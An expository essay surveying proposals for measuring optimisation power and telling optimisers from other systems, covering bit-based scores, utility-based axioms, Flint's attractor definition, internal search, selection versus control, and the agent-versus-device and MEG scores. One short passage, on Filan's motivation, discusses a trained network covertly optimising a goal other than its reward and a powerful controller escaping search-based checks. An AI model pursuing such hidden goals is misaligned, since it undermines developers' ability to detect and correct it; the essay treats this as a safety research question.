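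Yudkowsky answered Hanson by separating optimisation power from intelligence, which he now defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The new word, "cross-domain", means that the system can optimise in many kinds of task. Money helps in almost every kind of task, so the definition has to rely mainly on efficiency to distinguish clever systems from rich ones. It can also be hard to decide what is part of a system and what is one of its resources. A commenter on *Optimization* described two identical computers buried on the Moon, running the same software, only one of which has enough energy to get out. If the energy counts as a resource, the machines are equally intelligent but not equally powerful. The last step of the argument about AI risk depends on power, because people can lose control to a machine whether it is clever or merely rich. The distinction between cleverness and resources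 matters more when someone argues that cleverness alone would bring a machine that power.

Time and computing power are resources too. Tyler pointed out that if the measure ignores them, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best one. A program that examines a trillion routes one by one scores 40 bits even if it takes a century. Defenders of the measure replied that the score reflects what the program achieves, and that a program still searching when the flight leaves has achieved nothing. Tyler later largely accepted this, and added that someone then has to set the deadline, since the same search scores differently after ten minutes and after ten years. The score therefore depends on the machine and the time limit as well as the program.

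Legg made a different objection, that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth hill that any climber can follow to the top, while a larger target may be almost impossible to hit if the landscape is rough or misleading. The number of bits measures only how small the target is. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty, optimisation power and intelligence are separate things. A far better programmer might find writing a program like Deep Blue as easy as listing the Fibonacci numbers, yet the program would play just as strongly. This did not satisfy Legg, because Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify "the power of a mind", and a very simple program on modest hardware could score extremely high on the right problem. Yudkowsky's reply is adequate for grading the finished result, but a high score in one smooth landscape is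 poor evidence about what a system would do in a rough one.

Yudkowsky's proposal to measure intelligence by dividing the bits by the resources used does not give a program one fixed score, because the result can depend on how long the program runs. In a random search, the best of N options is on average better than all but about one in N of the possibilities, so it scores roughly log₂ N bits. A thousand tries give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Dividing by the number of tries gives 0.01 bits per try in the first case and 0.00002 in the second, so the same program rates as 500 times less intelligent in the longer search.

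In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that dividing by resources is "very naive". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Random search supports his point, since it would need about a trillion times as many tries to get 80 bits as to get 40, not twice as many.

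Hanson proposed using a production function, which describes how output depends on each input, to ask how much more a system would achieve with a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky doubted that this solves the problem. Economists compare unlike inputs through market prices, which depend on investors' judgments of value, so if investors judge badly, the prices are bad too. Prices also cannot measure the intelligence of the whole economy, because the economy itself produced them. A single mind may have no internal prices at all. If a program chooses two units of processing over one of memory, an observer cannot tell whether memory is worth less to it or the program uses memory badly.

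Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. He could still rank human engineers above natural selection, because engineers given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments as evolution has run would produce far better designs. But the ordering would not rank two programs that find equally good routes if one takes an hour and ten units of energy and the other takes two hours and five units, because neither has done better with the same resources.

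A "cross-domain" measure also requires the analyst to choose which domains to count and how to weight them. If one program scores 40 bits at chess and 5 at planning routes, and another scores 10 and 20, the first has the higher total, but it falls behind if routes count three times as much as chess. The analyst cannot avoid this choice by including every possible problem, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all of them. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked which domains Yudkowsky meant, and did not get a definite list.

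Even within chess, the analyst has to choose between the total number of bits, which grows with every game, and the average per game. A thousand copies of a program that scores 3 bits a game score 3,000 in a single round, though the average is still 3. But an average over a short series can mislead. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a solver that leaves three puzzles in the second-best, second-best and best of eight states, averaging 2.33 bits. Over a long run, the same solver might reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 and average almost 3. The total is a better guide than the average to how much a program has changed the world.

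### Scores that use utilities

All these scores depend on a ranking of outcomes, and Armstrong showed that such scores can be badly misleading when the outcome is uncertain. Among eight equally likely outcomes, a gamble that gives the best or the fourth-best with equal chances averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second-best for certain. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion and the rest are worth less than ten, the gamble is far better than the sure thing. If the value of the second-best outcome then rises to ten trillion minus one, the sure thing becomes far better. Both options still score 2 bits because the ranking has not changed.

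Armstrong also tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome, which makes the number of outcomes infinite. Getting the best ending for certain then has a baseline probability of zero, so it scores infinitely many bits. If a plan's score is still the average of its possible results' scores, weighted by their probabilities, then a plan with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of the best ending, and otherwise the worst, also scores infinitely many bits.

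Altair thinks optimisation needs only a ranking. Agents need utilities because they have to weigh uncertain prospects against each other. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by taking small steps that reduce their errors, never has to do this. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that anyone who compares two optimisers in an uncertain world has to weigh prospects, even if the optimisers do not. The analyst could use the bits as utilities and add them up over time, but would then just be treating rarity as a reward.

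*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to build utilities into the measure itself. The second-best of three outcomes should count for more, it proposes, when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is nearly as bad as the worst. The score must not depend on the arbitrary unit and zero point of the utilities. One way to ensure this is to measure every utility from the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ (Σ p(y) × [u(y) − u(w)] over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y) × [u(y) − u(w)] over all outcomes y)

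Here p is the baseline distribution and u is the utility function. The fraction is the share of expected utility, measured from the worst case, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

This does not achieve the post's aim. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 10, the second-best scores −log₂(12/13), or 0.12 bits. If its value rises from 2 to 9, nearly as good as the best, its score falls to 0.07 bits. The increase adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which moves the fraction closer to 1 and makes the better outcome look less exceptional.

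The post gives another reason for rejecting the formula, which is that adding an imaginary disaster with a hugely negative utility and no chance of happening would change the score. This is a serious fault, because an outcome that cannot happen decides whether utilities matter at all, but the score moves in the opposite direction to the one given in the post. According to the post, the score would fall towards zero because nearly all the utility would come from avoiding the disaster, which is guaranteed. In fact, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score of the second-best outcome, worth 9, from 0.07 bits to 0.99. All four real outcomes are now about 1,000 better than the worst, so the differences between them hardly matter, and the score approaches the 1 bit that Yudkowsky's own measure gives.

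A commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If the status quo means the expected utility under the baseline, the gains and losses cancel, so the denominator is zero.

John Wentworth, another researcher who writes about AI alignment, reached bits by a different route. He turned the utility function into a probability distribution that gives high probability to good outcomes:

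m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A code designed for this distribution gives good outcomes short descriptions, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average length, in bits, of a description of what happens. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows, the average length is a constant minus the expected utility. An action worth 3 therefore has a 1-bit advantage over an action worth 2. Multiply all the utilities by ten, which changes no choice, and the advantage becomes 10 bits. One commenter suggested that real systems may have a natural scale, since they choose better options more often without always choosing the best, and the scale would show how large a difference has to be before they bother. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find that scale.

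### Six conditions

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published three months later, starts from the conditions that a good measure should meet. Let p be the baseline distribution, let q and r be the distributions of outcomes that two actions would produce, and let E_q[u] be the expected utility under q. The score OP(p, q, u) should satisfy:

1. Continuity: very small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
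2. Scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
3. Translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β.
4. Zero for no gain: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q[u] > E_r[u].
6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

Convex-linearity means that a coin toss between two actions gets the average of their scores. The sequel adds an informal condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should reveal something that expected utility does not, and an impossible disaster should not distort it. One has to exclude utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because otherwise no measure could meet even the formal conditions. The scaling condition keeps the score unchanged as differences in utility shrink, but at complete indifference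 the score would have to jump to zero.

The sequel proves that the six formal conditions allow only measures of this form:

OP(p, q, u) = a × (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

where a is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on the action.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which requires an action's score to be the average of some function f(x) over outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability under the action. By strict monotonicity, this average must rank all actions exactly as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that two functions which rank every gamble alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so f(x) = a × u(x) + b. An action that leaves the baseline unchanged must score zero, so b = −a × E_p[u]. Substituting this into the average gives the formula. The scaling condition then requires a to halve whenever the utilities double.

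The score is the gain in expected utility, divided by a standard unit such as the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. For three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the baseline averages 2⅓. Getting 3 for certain scores 1/6, and an even gamble between 0 and 4 scores −1/12. This is the right order, whereas Yudkowsky's measure puts the gamble first. Adding an impossible disaster to the list of outcomes would enlarge the unit and move both scores closer to zero. A commenter on the earlier post suggested using the standard deviation of the baseline utilities instead. Impossible outcomes don't affect that unit, but it fails when the baseline utilities are all equal.

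The sequel presents this as an impossibility, but it is one only because of the informal condition. A gain in expected utility, measured in agreed units, can meet all six formal conditions, but it is not a new quantity that relates to utility as Shannon's information relates to probability. The sequel leaves open that some subtle choice of *a* might provide such a quantity, but calls the result moderately strong evidence against this.

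### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, for better or worse, and counts as optimisation only the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good result. The sequel measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

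D(p‖s) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x) / s(x))

It is zero when p and s are the same and grows as they move apart. For an action that improves on the baseline, the score is:

OP = the smallest D(p‖s) among all distributions s with E_s[u] ≥ E_q[u]

If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its magnitude is the size of the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

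When the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, getting 3 for certain changes the baseline drastically, because it makes the other two outcomes impossible. Giving the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 also yields an average of 3, but changes the baseline by only 0.14 bits. Getting 3 for certain therefore scores 0.14 bits, and the rest of the change counts as wasted motion. The even gamble between 0 and 4 averages less than the baseline and scores −0.02 bits. Including an impossible disaster among the outcomes would change neither score.

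The following comparison leaves aside cases in which Garrabrant's score becomes infinite.

| Condition | Yudkowsky's measure | Measured from the worst outcome | Garrabrant's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | no | no | yes |
| Scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| Translation | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero for no gain | no | no | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | no | no | yes |
| Convex-linearity | yes | yes | no |

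Without convex-linearity, an action's score is no longer an average of scores for outcomes. Suppose a passenger has an even chance of catching his flight, and a plan raises this to three in four. The plan scores 0.21 bits. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to follow it, his chance is five in eight, which scores 0.05 bits rather than half of 0.21. Losing convex-linearity also means that an observer can't score a single drive from its ending alone, because the score depends on the probabilities that the driver's actions produced, which the observer can't learn from one drive.

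The infinite cases are a practical drawback. A driver who is certain to reach the single best ending scores infinity if the baseline gives any worse ending a chance, so two perfect drivers in cities of very different difficulty get the same score. Swapping p and s in the divergence would avoid this. The best of eight equally likely endings would then score 3 bits, as it does in Yudkowsky's measure.

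Garrabrant's proposal handles utilities better than the others, but the analyst still has to supply the baseline and the goal, and the score doesn't account for the resources used. The sequel ends by suggesting that a utility function may already measure optimisation directly, which would make the comparison with information theory misleading, and that it may be better to start with a clear use for the measure and work back to a definition.

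## What separates an optimiser from other systems

Optimisation power is scored from the outcome, whatever kind of system produced it, so almost anything can score highly given a suitable goal and baseline. For example, a bottle cap keeps in water that would probably evaporate or spill without it. Someone who ranks full bottles above empty ones might therefore give the cap several bits of optimisation power, but few people would call it an optimiser.

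Writers on AI have proposed several ways to tell optimisers from everything else. Eight cases show where the proposals differ: a bottle cap, a ball rolling in a valley, a thermostat, a liver, a tree, a chess program, natural selection and a person.

### Predicting the end but not the path

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed that an observer should speak of optimisation when they can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it, and when no simpler description of the mechanism predicts as well. A coin that always lands heads does not meet this test, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than "it wants to land heads" and gives the same predictions.

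The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov passes this test. Yudkowsky explains in *Belief in Intelligence* that he plays chess too poorly to foresee Kasparov's moves. In any position he would guess the best move he could find, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. But he can predict that Kasparov will win if the two play each other.

A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a long series of fair coin tosses also has a predictable end and unpredictable steps, since about half of 1,000 tosses will be heads but nobody can predict each one. Yudkowsky's test can exclude the coins, because the even chance of heads on each toss is enough to predict the total without assuming a goal. Interfering with the coins supports the same conclusion. If someone places the first 100 coins heads up and tosses the other 900, about 450 of those will land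 heads, for a total of about 550. A system steering towards 500 heads would have produced only about 400 in the remaining tosses.

The bottle cap fails the test because its shape and stiffness explain why the water stays in, and the ball fails because gravity and friction explain why it settles at the bottom. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* thought the ball "wants" to minimise its potential energy. Another replied that if gravity counts, everything seems to count, and the word stops being useful.

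Yudkowsky presented his test as a guide to when to take the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one traces the currents through its circuits. From the design stance, one follows the instructions in its program and assumes the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals and information to the computer and works out which move would best serve those goals. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did best to treat the machine as a rational player. Dennett thought the intentional stance would also work on creatures on a distant planet if natural selection had shaped them, because selection favours creatures that respond suitably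 to their surroundings.

The stance is easy to apply too widely. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that without the stance. The always-heads coin fails for the same reason. Dennett was still willing to take the stance towards a thermostat, a clam and even lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". He also recommended that fruit growers in places with late spring storms choose apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He saw no point in separating the real beliefs from the metaphors in these examples, since the strategy works at least a little in all of them.

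Under Yudkowsky's criterion, whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on the observer. A tenant may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer can predict its behaviour from the wiring. Yudkowsky accepted this, and called the criterion more epistemic than physical. He said that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. Such a mind would not need to treat a person as an optimiser.

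Dennett considered the same problem when the philosopher Robert Nozick raised it as an objection. Nozick asked whether people would have no beliefs from the point of view of Martians who could predict the behaviour of every particle in a human body. In 1971 Dennett had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging readers from concluding that this makes belief subjective. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, he argued, but how well it works is "perfectly objective". His Martians can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. If they don't notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed something real.

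*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to make the verdict depend less on what the observer knows. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. An animal, however, seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation is likely to cover all of these and nothing else. The goal is what these behaviours have in common. An observer who knew the animal's physiology in detail would still find this common goal, and one who did not understand the thermostat would still be wrong to attribute such a goal to it.

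Yudkowsky's test identifies a property of a description, namely that it predicts better for its length than the alternatives available to some observer. In Dennett's later view, the system matters too, because how well a description works depends on what it describes.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, tried to define optimisation without referring to an observer's ignorance. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

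Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by searching for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. Starting from a guess of 1, it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope and repeats. The first step takes the guess from 1 to 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

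Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but it is smaller. The formula has another lowest point at −1.414, so a guess of −1 leads there instead. A guess of 100 makes the program overshoot further with each step until it breaks down. Any guess above 0 and up to 15 leads to the right answer. A person can therefore check the size of a basin, and Flint's mistake about this one does not affect his definition.

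He applies the same definition to a building site sealed in a chamber with workers, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls, the workers replace them. A great many starting arrangements of the chamber tend to lead to a finished house, though not one in which all the workers are dead.

The ball in the valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but only weakly, because a barrier or a change of shape from ball to cube would stop it. A robot there to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint calls this difference robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Robustness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between the ball alone and the ball with its robot. *Defining optimization* calls attractors such as the ball's resting place "boring optimization". Most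 definitions would include them, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

The bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the water stays where it is. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to return. A satellite is not an optimiser either, because after a push it follows a new orbit and does not return to the old one.

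Flint also excludes billiard balls, because nudging one changes where they all stop. But the balls come to rest after any nudge, and the states in which they are all at rest are a tiny share of the states they could be in. They fail Flint's test only if the analyst looks at where they stop and ignores their speeds. A system's behaviour is a fact about it, but an analyst still has to choose which features of that behaviour to describe and how small a target set must be.

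Flint also compares optimising systems by their retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target while leaving it equally good at reaching targets. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot push the ball to the top of the valley instead. No such change will make a ball roll uphill, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is easy to retarget with its dial, so retargetability alone doesn't show that a system is a strong optimiser.

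Duality is how cleanly an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A tree grows towards its full size even after being cut down at the base, but no separate part of it drives the growth of the rest. Flint rejects natural selection as the optimising part because it explains where the tree came from, not what drives its growth. He also rejects the DNA, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell.

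He concludes that the question "is this an optimiser?" often has no answer, and that people should ask instead whether a whole system is optimising. For example, a person who works to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy. It makes no more sense to ask whether the person's liver is the optimiser than to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

A critical review of *The ground of optimization* calls the phrase about disturbances redundant. A disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it still reaches the target. Without the phrase, the definition is the standard mathematical idea of an attractor. The reviewer's main complaint is that Flint leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning requirement,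 "optimisation risk" would include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these call for very different remedies.

The reviewer is right that Flint's category includes much more than dangerous machines, and Flint himself says it includes more than goal-directed agents. Robustness is still useful for the argument about AI risk, because people trying to stop a machine are one kind of disturbance.

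Under Flint's definition, optimisation is a property of a system together with its surroundings. A robot that always reaches its target on a smooth floor may never reach it on a staircase.

### Looking inside

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI safety researcher Filan (2018) wanted a definition that applies to the system by itself, for a practical reason. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to choose actions that earn a high reward. Without the developer's knowledge, the network may have come to optimise for something else that has so far coincided with the reward. The developer would like to discover this from the code before running it. Yudkowsky's test does not help, because someone who has the code can compute the network's behaviour mechanically.

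Filan argued against the idea that a system optimises a goal to the extent that the goal is better met than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap, a counterexample he credits to Abram Demski, meets this condition. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky would exclude the cap because "a rigid object" is a simpler description of it. But Filan was uneasy with this reasoning, because a clumsy program that makes complicated mistakes may be easy to predict from its code and still be optimising.

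He therefore added the example of his liver, which is too complicated for that reply to apply. If his liver stopped working or worked very differently, he would be ill or dead, and his bank balance would suffer. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine a liver that would make him much richer. Yet it seems absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

Yudkowsky's test can probably also exclude the liver as an optimiser of its owner's bank balance. A liver does the same work in a monk who has given up money, so assuming that it wants money doesn't help predict what it does. One commenter on Filan's post suggested calling the liver a health optimiser instead, because it affects the bank balance only through its owner's health. Another would require an optimiser to sense the thing it is supposed to control, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect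 what it senses to how it acts. That would exclude both the bottle cap, which senses nothing, and the liver, which senses the state of the blood but not a bank balance.

The commenters also considered whether the cap and the liver might both be merely "downstream from an optimizer", since someone designed the cap to keep water in and evolution shaped the liver. Filan agreed that origin mattered but thought the wording was too loose. Holiday Inns could not exist without the earth's crust, but nothing that was optimising the number of hotels produced the crust. Origin also cannot help a developer who has only the code, because two identical caps hold water in the same way even if one came about by accident.

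The opposite error is also possible, as Filan showed in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go and choosing moves that raise his chance of winning. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, ready to take over and play better if he falters or vanishes. Removing Filan would now raise his side's chance of winning, but this doesn't mean that he is playing to lose. Filan thinks that Flint's definition gives the right answer here, at least against a weaker opponent. Strictly, the definition applies to the system of the two players and the board, which tends towards a win, and it gives no way to credit Filan rather than Shin.

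A commenter on the same post described a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that the button creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Anyone who infers her goal from the effects of her actions will conclude that she hates paintings. To avoid this mistake, an observer has to know what she believes, or how she would act if the button did something else.

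These cases count against behavioural definitions, which depend only on what a system does, and in favour of structural ones, which depend on how it works inside. Filan had no structural definition. His best example was gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent but raises a score instead of lowering it. He calls it optimisation because he can see from how it works that each step improves the score a little.

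One commenter objected that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. The commenter's example was bubbles in boiling water, which are born, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but nobody feels sorry for them because everyone knows they are only water vapour. Filan replied that even if he understood a machine running UCB, a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain rewards, down to its physics, it would still seem to him to be optimising. This is a good reply, because the machine still compares its options even when someone knows how it does so. But in a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had yet found the definition he was asking for.

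*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on AI systems that learn to optimise, gives a partial answer. By its definition, as Demski (2019) quotes it in *Selection vs Control*, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A chess program that examines thousands of moves and scores each resulting position qualifies. The bottle cap, which the paper uses as an example, does not, and neither do the ball, the liver and the tree. A thermostat doesn't qualify either, because it stores a target temperature but never compares possible actions.

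Natural selection is harder to classify because it tests a vast number of variants, but no organism or habitat contains a formula for fitness. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"* uses the same definition to argue that people should be much more careful about using evolution as an analogy for the development of advanced AI.

Internal search is a property of the system itself. A chess program has it even on a computer with no opponent and no screen, where it can achieve nothing. Finding a search inside a machine therefore does not show how far the machine can steer the world.

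Sufficiently varied behaviour does restrict what can be inside a system, although it does not show whether the system uses an explicit search. Dennett observed that a thermostat connected to a water tank or a train instead of a boiler would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. If it had eyes, a knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would need a much more complicated interior, which would no longer work in a water tank.

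### Searching among candidates and steering a single course

Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought the definition based on internal search leaves out too much. A tree has no explicit goal and doesn't compare plans, but it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. He proposed dividing optimisation into selection and control.

In selection, a process produces candidates, gets a score for each and eventually outputs one. Failed candidates have no consequence except the time spent on them. In control, a system gets one attempt, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but can fly only one path. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with a device that could transport its user to any point in space and back, so he could keep trying places until he found the target.

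The difference between selection and control affects how an analyst measures optimisation power. With selection, the candidates and their scores are explicit, so the analyst can easily compare the output with a candidate picked at random. With control, the missile takes only one path, so the analyst has to imagine the others and choose a baseline.

Demski counts bottle caps as neither selectors nor controllers, because they have no meaningful sensors or ways to act. Thermostats and plants are controllers. A chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selection among the ones it examines. According to Demski, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search can only be as good as the program's model of the world, but the controller has to succeed in the world itself.

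The two kinds also combine in other ways. Natural selection is a selection process, and it produces controllers such as trees. A clever search algorithm works partly by control, because each test takes computing time and the algorithm has to choose what to try next. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes a related distinction between systems that use predictions to reach an outcome and systems that selection has shaped to achieve it. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are selective, since none of them needs to predict anything.

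Demski could not find a precise boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. His closest attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Each loss counts for a gambler working out which slot machine pays best, so this is control, even though his choices do not change the machines. But natural selection does not fit this definition of selection, because it works continuously on living populations and never produces a final output.

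Demski also considered whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. An engineer can study how a chess program searches for moves or how well it plays against a human. If so, the distinction is between ways of describing a system. Otherwise, selection concerns what happens inside a process, and control concerns how a system performs in its surroundings. Demski ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused, which is reasonable given that he had presented the distinction as a rough grouping.

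His strongest point about risk is that a controller could do serious harm without any internal search. He thought such a system would be less likely to plan a betrayal in advance, but it could still push powerfully towards an outcome nobody wanted. A developer who checked only for internal search would miss this danger.

### The eight cases compared

The table uses internal search as the structural test because Filan left his own definition open. Where a writer did not discuss a case, the verdict comes from applying the definition.

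| Case | Is the end easier to predict than the path, with no simpler description? | Does it return to a small target set after a disturbance? | Does it search internally for a high score? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Neither |
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes, weakly | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | For a tenant, perhaps; for an engineer, no | Yes, together with the room and boiler | No | Control |
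| Liver | Not for its owner's income; perhaps for health | No answer for the liver alone | No | Control of the blood, not of income |
| Tree | Yes, for most observers | Yes, together with soil and air | No | Control |
| Chess program | Yes, for human observers | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes | Control, with selection inside |
| Natural selection | Yes, for most observers | Yes, where varied populations end up similarly well adapted | Disputed: it tries variants but stores no objective | Selection |
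| Person | Yes, except for a mind that could predict the brain mechanically | Yes, together with suitable surroundings | Yes, when comparing plans | Control, with selection inside when planning |

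## Attempts to measure goal-directedness and capability in AI systems

Researchers have scored goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour, by testing how well an assumed goal predicts what the system does. For example, they could check whether the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees predicts what a thermostat does. Others have measured capability by the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete. Optimisation power is related to both but differs from each. A mouse may pursue cheese single-mindedly but be too weak to reach it, and a very capable system may make little use of its abilities.

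### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and considers two kinds of explanation for its moves. The triangle may be a device, which follows a table that gives its next move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Either may make mistakes at an unknown rate.

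The observer starts with even odds, then works out how probable the triangle's actual path would be under each explanation, averaging over the possible tables and the four balloons. The ratio of these probabilities gives the new odds. This avoids the main objection to using Yudkowsky's measure as evidence, because it compares how probable the actual path would be if there were an optimiser with how probable it would be if there were not.

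The odds that the triangle is an agent rather than a device show how sure an observer can be that it has a goal, not how well it pursues the goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to one. The indirect trip gave stronger evidence than the direct one because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

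The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device if an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if it may occasionally change its goal. The observer classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but following walls was not among the four goals it considered. It also gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although giving each direction a one in four chance would have predicted the path better.

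Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on the observer's background knowledge and assumptions. They also describe a more general observer, who treats every computer program as a possible device and prefers programs that are short and fast. This observer might see agents everywhere, because a description of an agent has to specify only its goal, and the planning adds no length. They suggest correcting this by counting the bits that describe the goal twice. The correction may be sensible, but it shows how much the classification can depend on a setting that someone has to choose.

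### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a continuous score instead of a choice between agent and device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much an observer's predictions improve by assuming the system has a goal.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose its goal is to get the cheese, with a utility of +1 for success and −1 for failure. This does not settle how the mouse will behave, because it may be good or bad at pursuing the goal. The observer therefore considers a whole family of predictions, one for each level of competence, and makes each as random as that level allows. For a single choice, these predictions have the form:

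P(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it chooses the better action more often. The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

MEG = average of ln P(action taken) − ln (1 / number of actions)

Here the best β is ln 2, which makes going towards the cheese four times as likely as going away, or 80% to 20%. The calculation is then:

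MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 using natural logarithms, or 1 bit. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Yudkowsky's measure also gives the perfect mouse 1 bit, since a random mouse would get the cheese half the time. For this single choice, the MEG of any mouse that does better than chance equals the value from Garrabrant's proposal with the two distributions swapped and random movement as the baseline. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utilities with a negative β. Yudkowsky's measure would give it 0. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Without that change, MEG measures how closely behaviour depends on an outcome,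 whether the system makes that outcome more or less likely.

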